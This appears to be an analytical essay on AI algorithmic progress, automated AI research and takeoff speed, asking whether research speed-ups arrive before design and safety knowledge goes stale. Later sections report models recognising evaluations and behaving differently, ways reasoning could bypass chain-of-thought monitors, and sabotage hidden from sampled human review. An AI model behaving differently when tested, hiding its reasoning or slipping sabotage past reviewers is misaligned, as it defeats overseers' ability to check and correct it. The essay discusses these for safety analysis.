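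Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a model can improve while keeping an old design. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built it on the same base as Kimi K3, released in July, and mainly added much more reinforcement learning. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculated that the new model would narrow the gap between the best open and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3.

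### Better data and better recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and his co-author Jerry Han tested which parts of pretraining had brought the gains. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. The model recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented language model, and differed in architecture, training settings and the rule for adjusting the network's weights.

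Patel and Han compared models by their combined score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They could not use pretraining loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. They calculated how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score with the newer data or the newer recipe.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Average gain a year |
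|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Better model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |

The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe did not need new data to work. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, developers were starting from copies of the whole web and training a separate program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

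The largest runs in the experiment used 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less at full scale. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs for better text, while a large model has room for almost anything useful. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same material many times, which tends to give worse results than using more text of lower average quality.

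The experiment probably understates the value of the model changes too. According to Patel and Han, these changes mainly helped by making larger training runs possible. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Many improvements to the training recipe removed one of these obstacles. A change that saves no compute in a small run has a measured efficiency gain of zero, even if it makes a run a hundred times larger possible.

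Kimi K3, a recent model, combines several new techniques. 佘 lists a new rule for adjusting the network's numbers, a way of relating distant pieces of text with less computation, new connections between layers, and a new way of dividing the network into specialised parts. Moonshot, its developer, credits the model's improvement to this original work on architecture, but it has an interest in saying so because American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models.

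### The move to Transformers

Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their figures leave out the largest change of model, from the older LSTM to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues started from the LSTM. They trained both kinds of network at several small sizes, measured how the Transformer's advantage grew, and extended that trend to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, which was their figure for a notable model of 2023 and less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 used. They then added estimates for other improvements.

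| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The second row concerns how developers divide a larger compute budget. A 2020 rule was that most of it should go to larger networks. In 2022 researchers found that the network and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give almost the same results in small runs but diverge at larger scales.

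The exact figures are uncertain. The largest Transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained for this comparison had only about 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when extrapolated to 2023 scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which may make the older design look worse than it is. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total found here, and better data may explain part of the difference.

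Gundlach and colleagues judged that better data had brought a gain of threefold at most, a figure they called highly uncertain, while Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain. One study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, in runs 10 to 1,000 times larger than Patel and Han's. This is consistent with data quality mattering less at larger scales, but the studies used different measures and collections.

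They agree much more about the network itself. After the Transformer arrived, changes to the model saved only a modest amount of compute at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four of the main improvements since 2017. The modern version was better by about the same factor at every size they tried, so none of those improvements had an advantage that grew with size, as the Transformer's did.

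This means a fast measured rate of algorithmic progress can come from a single discovery made years earlier. For example, developers might build a series of ever larger models that all use "mixture of experts", a version of the Transformer that runs only a few parts of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because developers keep using more compute.

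### What reasoning models changed

According to Anthropic, all current frontier models still use the Transformer, which dates from 2017. GPT-2 learned by predicting text in 2019, and today's frontier models still begin their training that way. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, changed the training that follows. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is more than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for six years of changes to model recipes. However, the two figures come from different tests, and reasoning models also cost more to run.

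More reinforcement learning also changed where a model's abilities come from, because training can reinforce a method that no person has written down if it leads to correct answers. This was a major change in how models are trained, but developers could apply it to the networks they already had, so they didn't need a new basic design.

The Transformer may have lasted because it is very hard to beat, or because few people are trying to replace it. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer helped invent the Transformer, argues that researchers have strong incentives to fix problems within the current approach. It notes that animals learn continuously and from much less data, and it would be surprised if no major breakthroughs remained. Byrnes goes further and expects a wholly new design to replace language models.

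A new design would also have to compete with years of improvements to the Transformer. It might be five times as efficient as the Transformer when both were equally well tuned. But if its early versions lost a factor of ten because nobody had yet tuned their settings, data and chip code, they would be only half as efficient, and researchers might abandon the design before finding out how good it was. AI agents could change this by cheaply tuning many unusual designs at once.

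### What AI has improved so far

AI's contributions differ in how much of a model's design they change. Tuning improves the settings, code or training of an existing design. A new component replaces one of its parts. A new basic design would replace the foundation, as the Transformer did.

The best-documented cases involve tuning existing programs. In Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program, Claude's speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Clark's *Automating AI Research* gives intermediate results of 16.5-fold in November and 30-fold in February. The speed-up doubled about every two and a half months, and much of the total therefore came from steady gains across several models.

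Clark also describes several projects that use AI to write kernels, the low-level code that carries out a network's calculations on a chip. Meta has used language models to write kernels for its own systems. Faster kernels let a company train a larger model on the same chips, but they don't change the calculations a network performs.

AI has more freedom in contests to train small models quickly. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving the training of nanochat, a small language model. He reported that it found about 20 helpful changes, all of which also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute multiplier of about 1.12. Experienced people had already worked on the project before the agent made these improvements.

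METR tests new models with a version of another such contest, the NanoGPT Speedrun. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 used the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which adds extra constraints (METR, 2026). Strong results on this task were one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

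AI agents do less well at the later stages of training. In a test called PostTrainBench, an agent trains a small open-weight model further to raise its score on a particular benchmark. According to Clark, the best agents had reached average scores of 25% to 28% by April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. The best agents of late 2026 are newer, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

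There are fewer examples of new components. The Claude agents designed their own training methods when they studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In March 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax said it had let its M2.7 model update its own memory and build dozens of skills into the software around it to help with reinforcement learning experiments.

The most ambitious example is *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the AI company doubleAI. It describes an agent that works inside a network's training run. The agent examines the network's internal state to look for what the network is failing to learn, then changes the data, the training goal, the rule for adjusting the network or the architecture. It also builds the tools it needs. doubleAI tried the method on nanochat.

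This is closer to AI designing AI than a search for better settings is. But the agent starts from an existing network and repairs its weaknesses, so its changes are better described as new components. The results also come from the company itself and were obtained on a small model. A repair that helps a small network may be useless in a large one that never had the problem.

| Case | What AI changed | Kind of change |
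|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-code test | Speed of a fixed training program | Tuning |
| Kernel writing at Meta and elsewhere | Speed of calculations on a chip | Tuning |
| Karpathy's nanochat experiment | About 20 details of training | Tuning |
| PostTrainBench | Further training of small models | Tuning |
| Anthropic's supervision experiment | Method for training a strong model under a weak one | New component |
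| MiniMax M2.7 | Memory and software around the model | New component |
| doubleAI's agent | Data, training goal and architecture of a small model | New component |

Automated search for designs is older than these agents. Clark mentions neural architecture search, in which a program tries many arrangements of a network and keeps the ones that score best. People usually choose the building blocks in advance, so the program can find a better arrangement but cannot invent a different kind of block. A language model that writes its own code does not have this limit, so the lack of more radical results from these models so far is more informative than it was for the older programs.

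### No known basic design from AI

As of early December 2026, there is no well-known public case of a frontier model using a new basic design that AI originated. Clark, drawing on results up to April, thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. OpenAI's models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, such as Navier–Stokes, which weakens his argument, although AI design, unlike mathematics, also depends on experiments.

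The lack of a public case is weak evidence that AI can't produce such a jump. Anthropic observes that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. If they appeared at random, once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given year would be 82%. If AI had doubled that pace, the chance would still be 67%, and at ten times the pace it would be 14%. A year without a new basic design is therefore some evidence against an enormous acceleration, but almost none against a moderate one.

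Secrecy weakens the evidence further. A company that found a much better design would have good reason to hide it, and METR could not publish most of the evidence that shaped its conclusions about Anthropic. Researchers also need time to recognize a better design. An AI system could have proposed one as important as the Transformer in the summer of 2026, and researchers might still be testing it on small models.

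The tasks that people give to AI also favour tuning. Most of the cases above involve small models and scores that a computer can calculate quickly. An agent working under these conditions would probably have missed the better balance between model size and data, because its advantage appears only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs might even do worse than existing ones at small sizes but better at large ones. To find such designs, a company would have to let AI use far more compute on ideas that look bad at first.

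AI may not need a new basic design to speed up progress greatly. Anthropic and Clark both argue that most progress comes from scaling up a model, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that AI already does well. Small gains can also compound. If Karpathy's agent could repeat its 1.12-fold improvement 51 times, the total would match the 352-fold gain from the Transformer, though each round would probably yield a smaller gain than the last.

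Tuning alone might eventually stop producing gains, since most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 depended on one rare discovery, the Transformer. But building ever larger Transformers took years of engineering, of a kind that AI can now speed up. Better data also brought large gains, and Patel and Han note that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training small models on different text and comparing the results. The more of the remaining progress comes from data and engineering, the longer AI can speed it up without replacing the Transformer.

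## Whether large gains can come before design knowledge is out of date

Cleaner data, faster chip code and steadier training runs can speed up AI research without replacing the Transformer, but AI researchers could also use the extra speed to find a very different design. If AI makes researchers many times as fast while frontier models still resemble today's, people will have a period in which they can use the extra labour to study systems they partly understand. If designs change beyond recognition while the labour speed-up is still small, people will face very capable AI with knowledge that applies only to earlier designs.

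### The argument that gains come first

The argument starts from the premise that AI gradually becomes useful for research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano expects AI to propose ideas, spot their flaws and suggest fixes well before it can double the pace of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in the summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with code, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles.

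The researchers agreed only about the early part of the path. Their predictions diverged about what would happen once AI developers worked on their own, and one compared that point to an "event horizon" beyond which they could not see. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews support the premise for moderate speed-ups but provide little evidence about a hundredfold one.

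The argument also assumes that existing designs can still be improved a lot. Researchers can mostly improve data, network components and chip code separately, then combine the results. Ten independent improvements of 30% each would make a model almost 14 times as efficient. The usual objection is that such improvements get harder to find. That would make the gains smaller or slower, but the design would still be familiar.

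Christiano also argues that no training method he can foresee requires a system to go from low to high intelligence in one step. Developers keep training as ability rises, he says, so they never have to rely on knowledge of a weak system to handle a drastically stronger one. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect the nature of AI to change a lot. Reasoning models fit his account fairly well, because developers built them by adding to existing methods. Still, knowledge that remains useful after each small step can be useless after 20 of them.

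Finally, the argument depends on people using the faster research to learn about AI as well as to improve it. Christiano expects that an AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But he accepts that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. Market pressure therefore won't make them use the extra labour for it, and people could waste the opportunity even if the gains come first.

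### The argument that designs change first

The opposite argument holds only if the labour speed-up stays small until a new design arrives. Byrnes makes the strongest claim in support of this, that language models will remain research aids and never do whole projects without human help. A weaker claim would also be enough, that current models can't learn to judge long, open-ended projects. People would then keep doing that part of the work, which would limit the speed-up until a different kind of AI could take it over.

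Someone must also find that design. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) considers the same problem in chip design and argues that reasoning models are more likely than human architects to find new paradigms, because they can connect ideas from fields that no single specialist knows. It disagrees with critics who expect automated search to find better versions of existing chips but miss the changes that matter most. As evidence, it points out that AlphaGo and AlphaZero discovered opening moves that no human player had considered.

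The comparison with Go is weak because Go programs found new strategies in a game with fixed rules. AI inventing a new basic design for AI would be a closer test, but no such case is publicly known. The paper also accepts that a change as radical as quantum computing may require physical insights that reasoning about ordinary digital circuits can't provide. But if the paper is right, a speed-up in research labour will itself bring new designs sooner, and the two will be hard to separate.

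The last premise is that old knowledge will be of little use. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that robust methods tend to be simple and that researchers tend to find them late. For example, most neural networks for decades passed their signals through S-shaped curves called sigmoids. During training, corrections pass backwards through the layers, and each sigmoid shrinks them at least fourfold. Ignoring the network's weights, at most about a millionth of a correction remains after ten layers. The later ReLU function largely avoids this problem because it sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yudkowsky expects people to build the first dangerous AI with methods as immature as the sigmoid.

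The example supports his point about late discoveries better than the idea that knowledge expires, because researchers replaced one part of the network and most of what they knew about training still applied. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures before it. The first may be true, but Christiano rejects the second. For example, people can study deception in models too weak to do serious harm. How useful such lessons are depends on how different the later systems are, so this dispute also depends on how fast designs change.

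### A model of the order

A simple model shows what determines whether large gains come before design knowledge is out of date. Suppose that design knowledge expires after software efficiency doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold gain, and that the labour speed-up starts at 1 and doubles each time efficiency has doubled a fixed number of times. The speed-up must double 3.32 times to reach tenfold, because 2<sup>3.32</sup> is about 10.

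| Software doublings needed to double the labour speed-up | Tenfold labour speed-up arrives after | Labour speed-up when knowledge expires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 software doublings | 32 |
| 3 | 10.0 software doublings | 10 |
| 4 | 13.3 software doublings | 5.7 |
| 6 | 19.9 software doublings | 3.2 |

If the labour speed-up doubles with every two software doublings, people reach a tenfold speed-up 3.4 software doublings before their design knowledge is out of date. If each doubling of the speed-up takes four software doublings, their knowledge is out of date when AI has made them less than six times as fast.

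Whether large gains come before design knowledge is out of date depends only on the number of software doublings that the knowledge lasts divided by the number needed to double the labour speed-up. Large gains come first if this ratio is above 3.32. They would therefore come first if knowledge lasted 20 software doublings and the speed-up took four to double, or if knowledge lasted ten and the speed-up took two, because the ratio is five in both cases.

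Faster progress doesn't change whether large gains come before design knowledge is out of date, because it brings both forward by the same proportion. Software efficiency doubles in 7.6 months if it triples every year, and in 3.6 months if it grows tenfold a year. A forecast that AI will transform research by 2028 therefore does not settle whether people will still understand AI designs when it does.

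The model leaves out two important possibilities. One discovery could replace the basic design and make knowledge expire suddenly, and people could renew their knowledge as they go. The figure of ten doublings is also an assumption. It is slightly more than the gain in pretraining efficiency from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026, which was 700-fold, or about 9.5 doublings.

### How long the useful period would last

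Even when large gains come first, people may have little time to use them. In the favourable case, software doubles another 3.4 times between the labour speed-up reaching ten and design knowledge going out of date. With equal shares for labour and experiment compute, software then improves 3.2 times as fast. If efficiency normally triples every year, each doubling takes 2.4 months instead of 7.6, so the knowledge is out of date after about eight months. That period would bring as much research labour as 80 months at the old speed, but only as much software progress as about 25 months. It shortens to about six months if the labour speed-up keeps rising from 10 to 32, as it does in the model.

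The calculation by Chan and colleagues for fully automated research gives a much shorter period. They average earlier estimates for three fields of AI research. On these averages, each doubling of software efficiency makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months, as they assume. If design knowledge expires after ten doublings, the remaining 1.5 take about three weeks.

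Longer-lasting design knowledge would add little time. If it lasted 20 doublings in the same calculation, people would still have less than two months after the tenfold pace arrived, because each doubling is shorter than the one before. Slowing the later doublings would give them more time than making their knowledge last twice as long.

These figures describe one favourable path for AI progress. Chan and colleagues leave out shortages of compute and data, and the ranges for two of the three fields include returns to research too low for progress to accelerate. If returns were that low, knowledge would last longer in calendar time, but automated researchers alone would not make progress ten times faster.

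### Which knowledge expires first

Ten doublings can't be right for every kind of knowledge, and the order of events may differ from one kind to another.

The relation between loss and training compute has been among the most durable pieces of design knowledge. Researchers have revised its constants and the best balance between data and model size, but they still use its general form. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can't use it to forecast what reinforcement learning adds, so the relation covers less of model-building than it did in 2022.

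Forecasts by date have been less reliable. The trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2022 to 2025, if extended, would have predicted less than half of the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. The scaling law may have held throughout, since more compute or better methods could explain the difference. But a government or safety team that planned around the earlier trend would have had far less time than it expected.

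Engineering skill, such as knowing how to keep a large training run stable, mostly carries over from one Transformer to the next, but the labour speed-up itself could cause people to lose it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI research, they could lose both the expertise and the opportunities they need to find and fix problems. An engineer who has not debugged a training run for two years may no longer be able to do it, even if the design has not changed.

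Tests go out of date much faster. SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real problems in software projects. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reports that the best models scored around 20% when the test was released in August 2024 and that several scored over 85% by early 2026. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubled only about two and a half times in that period. In every row of the model's table, such a test would be useless well before labour speeds up tenfold. Developers can keep using the same method by writing harder problems of the same kind.

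When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and adding more tests of the same kind would not fix this. According to Lermen, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing that recognition made misaligned behaviour modestly more common.

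Safety methods vary most, because some rely on a single feature of a design. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words, so a person or another AI can check them for signs of deception or sabotage. This works only if the model does its important thinking in the text and the text reflects that thinking. Lermen describes research on models that feed their internal numbers into the next step without turning them into words, and on models that compute while writing meaningless filler text.

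An AI researcher looking for efficiency would have a reason to adopt such methods, because a piece of text chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the thousands of numbers inside the network. Dropping the words could end this kind of monitoring completely, even if it made a model only 30% more efficient, which is less than half a doubling of software efficiency. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

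The most likely outcome is therefore mixed. Large gains could arrive while scaling laws and much engineering knowledge still hold, but after current tests and some of the most convenient safety methods have stopped working. A company could then predict how well its next model will perform without knowing how it will behave. Recognising a design is also easier than understanding it. Pachocki describes pretraining as both simpler and less interpretable than the techniques developers build around it.

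### Whether AI could renew the knowledge

AI researchers that make design knowledge out of date could also replace it. They could run new scaling experiments after every design change, write harder tests and look for new ways to detect deception. Knowledge would keep up as long as this work took less time than the next doubling of software efficiency.

Suppose that catching up with one doubling used to take six months of study. At a tenfold labour speed-up, a doubling takes 2.4 months. If AI does three quarters of the study ten times as fast, and the rest still needs people or slow tests, catching up takes just under two months, and design knowledge stays current. If half still needs people or slow tests, catching up takes 3.3 months, and design knowledge falls almost a month further behind with every doubling.

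Christiano's argument gives some reason for optimism, since the same labour speeds up both capabilities and alignment research. Lermen expects it to speed up capabilities research more. A new training method either improves a score or doesn't, which makes it easy to train AI to find such methods. Alignment has few such measures, and researchers don't agree on what some of its goals mean, such as how an AI should act when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

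In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort in capabilities research having evaluation problems too. These problems could also slow the automation of that research, and companies that want to automate valuable work will put a lot of effort into solving them. But he finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may do less damage, and AI may become good at science in general only after an intelligence explosion has used up much of the time that alignment research needed.

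New design knowledge that AI produces quickly on small models is useful only if it holds for large ones, and it may not. Claude agents devised a method for supervising a strong model with a weaker one, but it did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Companies could also slow the changes that make design knowledge obsolete. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A limit based on loss alone would miss changes to reinforcement learning.

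### Whether people could check the results

Lermen estimates that ten thousand AI agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day for people to check, and that a thousand people working full time could read about 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew with the world's computing power, the gap would reach about a million to one within four years.

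People wouldn't need to read everything, since much of it would be routine code and failed attempts. Christiano argues that in almost every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. A reader can often verify in an hour a result that took months to find. Reviewers could also find common problems by checking random samples. If 1% of the results shared a flaw that reviewers could recognise, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them.

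Random checks would probably miss rare problems. If 20 pieces of work contained deliberate sabotage and reviewers read one piece in 10,000 at random, they would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing any of the 20. Other AI systems could pick out suspicious work, but people would need a reason to trust those systems, which is part of what alignment research has to provide. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking an automated process after it has been right a few times.

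The new knowledge that matters most is also the hardest to check. People can test a claim about current models by experimenting on them. But a convincing claim that a safety method will still work on the next design may be wrong, and nobody can test it fully until that design exists. Testing small versions of the new design would help if the behaviour in question appears in them. A company could also ask its AI researchers to predict how a new model will behave before they see any results. Accurate predictions across several changes of design would be a better reason to trust their work than a persuasive report.

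Lack of access to AI systems may limit experts' ability to check them as much as the difficulty of the task does. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research for their own use. Outside experts would then be studying older designs, so their knowledge would go out of date sooner than the companies' own.

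### What the doubled pace of 2026 shows

Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while its models were still Transformers first trained to predict text. This is evidence that some gains can come before the basic design changes. If AI caused a good part of the increase, it also counts against the view that today's AI is too weak to speed up research noticeably.

Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI's contribution to research labour grew a great deal while scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress, less than he would have expected for so large an increase in labour. This suggests that a modest improvement in AI can greatly increase the labour speed-up, which is necessary for large gains to come before design knowledge is out of date.

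A rough calculation connects his point to the model. If software used to account for half of progress and the other half did not speed up, a doubled overall pace means software improved three times as fast. Its efficiency would then have grown 27-fold in a year (about 4.8 doublings) instead of threefold. The labour speed-up over the same year depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The table assumes equal shares for labour and experiment compute.

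| AI's share of the acceleration | Labour speed-up | Software doublings per doubling of the labour speed-up | Tenfold labour speed-up arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 software doublings |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.9 software doublings |
| 37% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10 software doublings |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 16 software doublings |

If design knowledge lasts ten doublings, the large gains come before it is out of date as long as AI caused more than about 37% of the acceleration. METR guesses 80%. nostalgebraist instead explains the acceleration as Anthropic benefiting belatedly from large-scale reinforcement learning, which would make AI's share much lower. In that case, software changed a great deal while AI's help with research grew little, and design knowledge is on course to go out of date before the large gains come.

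The result also depends on how long knowledge lasts. Even with METR's 80%, anything that lasts fewer than 5.7 software doublings goes out of date before the labour speed-up reaches tenfold, and that would include a test like SWE-bench Verified.

A doubled pace is weak evidence about much larger speed-ups. Davidson thinks it counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. It also can't show how far AI could improve algorithms if training runs stopped growing, because they kept growing throughout 2026. If compute did cap the pace, people would have more time to keep their knowledge current.

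Outsiders also have limited grounds for calling the designs of 2026 recognisable. Anthropic has said that frontier models still use the Transformer, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a model can keep its basic architecture while changing in ways that make existing safety methods fail. Companies could measure how well older knowledge holds up by giving a team only the tests, forecasts and safety methods of 2024 and asking it to predict how a model of late 2026 behaves. Repeating the exercise for each new model would show how many software doublings each kind of knowledge lasts.

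## What this implies for the speed of takeoff

If design knowledge lasts for a certain number of software doublings, faster doublings leave people less time to renew it. A 2025 simulation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought converts doublings into months. It begins when AI takes over all the work of AI researchers, so it estimates how fast takeoff will be but not when it will start.

### Simulating fully automated research

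In the simulation, a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour rises 900-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed. The company never pauses for safety checks or legal review. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of earlier progress, so six years' worth of software progress equals three years' worth of overall progress.

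The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the old rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers working in parallel doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

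Other methods suggested a 10- to 28-fold initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious. They note that weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements by then.

To estimate how far AI software is from its limits, Davidson and Houlden start by comparing it with human learning. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, while the first AI able to do all AI research might need 10<sup>28</sup> to train, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They expect much more room for improvement beyond that, partly because the brain learns from very little data for its size. They allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements in total, each worth about a year of progress at the old rate. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls steadily to zero.

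| Progress at the old rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

With every input to Forethought's equations at its median, AI makes about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. The next table shows which input matters most by giving the results of changing one at a time.

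| Input changed | Progress in the first year at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to the limits | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Value of parallel researchers | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The result depends most on the returns to research. Forethought considers the distance to the limits of software especially uncertain, but this distance makes little difference at median returns, because progress slows long before software reaches the limits. It matters much more at high returns. With an *r* of 3.6, software reaches the limit within the first year, making about 6, 11 or 16 years of progress in that year, depending on where the limit is. Ten years of progress in one year therefore requires both high returns and a distant limit.

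All these results assume that labour can partly replace experiments, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If labour and experiment compute are strong complements, even the median initial speed-up of 8 is probably too high. But the simulation also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would add to progress.

Forethought also ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually during five years of growing compute. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. But that version also used a higher median *r* of 1.7 and a more distant limit, so the increase does not show that a gradual handover leads to faster progress.

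### Retraining and the length of each round

As software progress speeds up, more improvements pile up between training runs unless the company spends some of its efficiency gains on shorter runs.

Forethought modelled retraining by halving training time each time the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. In a typical accelerating case, the pace then doubles after every six software doublings instead of every five, so an eightfold speed-up takes 18 doublings instead of 15. The chance of three years of progress in one year is almost the same with retraining (57%) as without it (56%). *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also treats retraining as a possible but not decisive bottleneck.

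This assumes that training time can keep halving. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord examines what happens if it can't. If rounds of improvement take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If round n instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds still keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, so no finite period contains infinitely many of them, however large each improvement is.

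A research loop can accelerate while its slowest step still limits how fast it can go. Suppose, for example, that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that the first round takes six months of research, three of training and one of testing.

| Round | Research | Training | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month | 7 months |
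| 3 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1 month | 5.5 months |
| 4 | 0.8 months | 3 months | 1 month | 4.8 months |
| 5 | 0.4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 4.4 months |

Research speed first takes ten months to double, and later little more than four. No round can take less than four months, so growth settles at a steady rate. If the company also halved its training time every round, the month of testing would limit how short a round could get.

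Ord expects takeoff to go roughly in stages, with growth speeding up as AI shortens each round of improvement, continuing at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can't get much shorter, and finally leveling off. Some loops are much quicker than a training run. For example, an AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful improvements without changes to the underlying model.

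A minimum length for each round rules out infinite growth, but takeoff could still be fast. If AI research ran at a constant ten times its old speed, every year would bring a decade of progress. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then see whether the rounds are still getting shorter.

### What forecasters expect

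Published forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about a tripling of the pace of progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about the automation of research. Cotra extrapolated from the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic.

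| Forecast | Date | Prediction | Does it assume compounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, experts | August 2025 | 20% chance of a tripled pace over two years, before 2029 | Left to each forecaster |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same | Left to each forecaster |
| Forethought | August 2025 | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one after full automation | Yes, while *r* is above 1 |
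| Clark | 2026 | 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028 | Not necessarily |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, on a "naive extrapolation" | Yes |

The METR pilot defined a tripled pace as two years in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For this to happen before 2029, the two years must start by the beginning of 2027. If the pace is now twice the old one and rises steadily to four times by the end of 2028, it will average three times the old pace and just meet the condition. This comparison is rough because METR's later finding of a doubled pace covers a single company and uses a different baseline.

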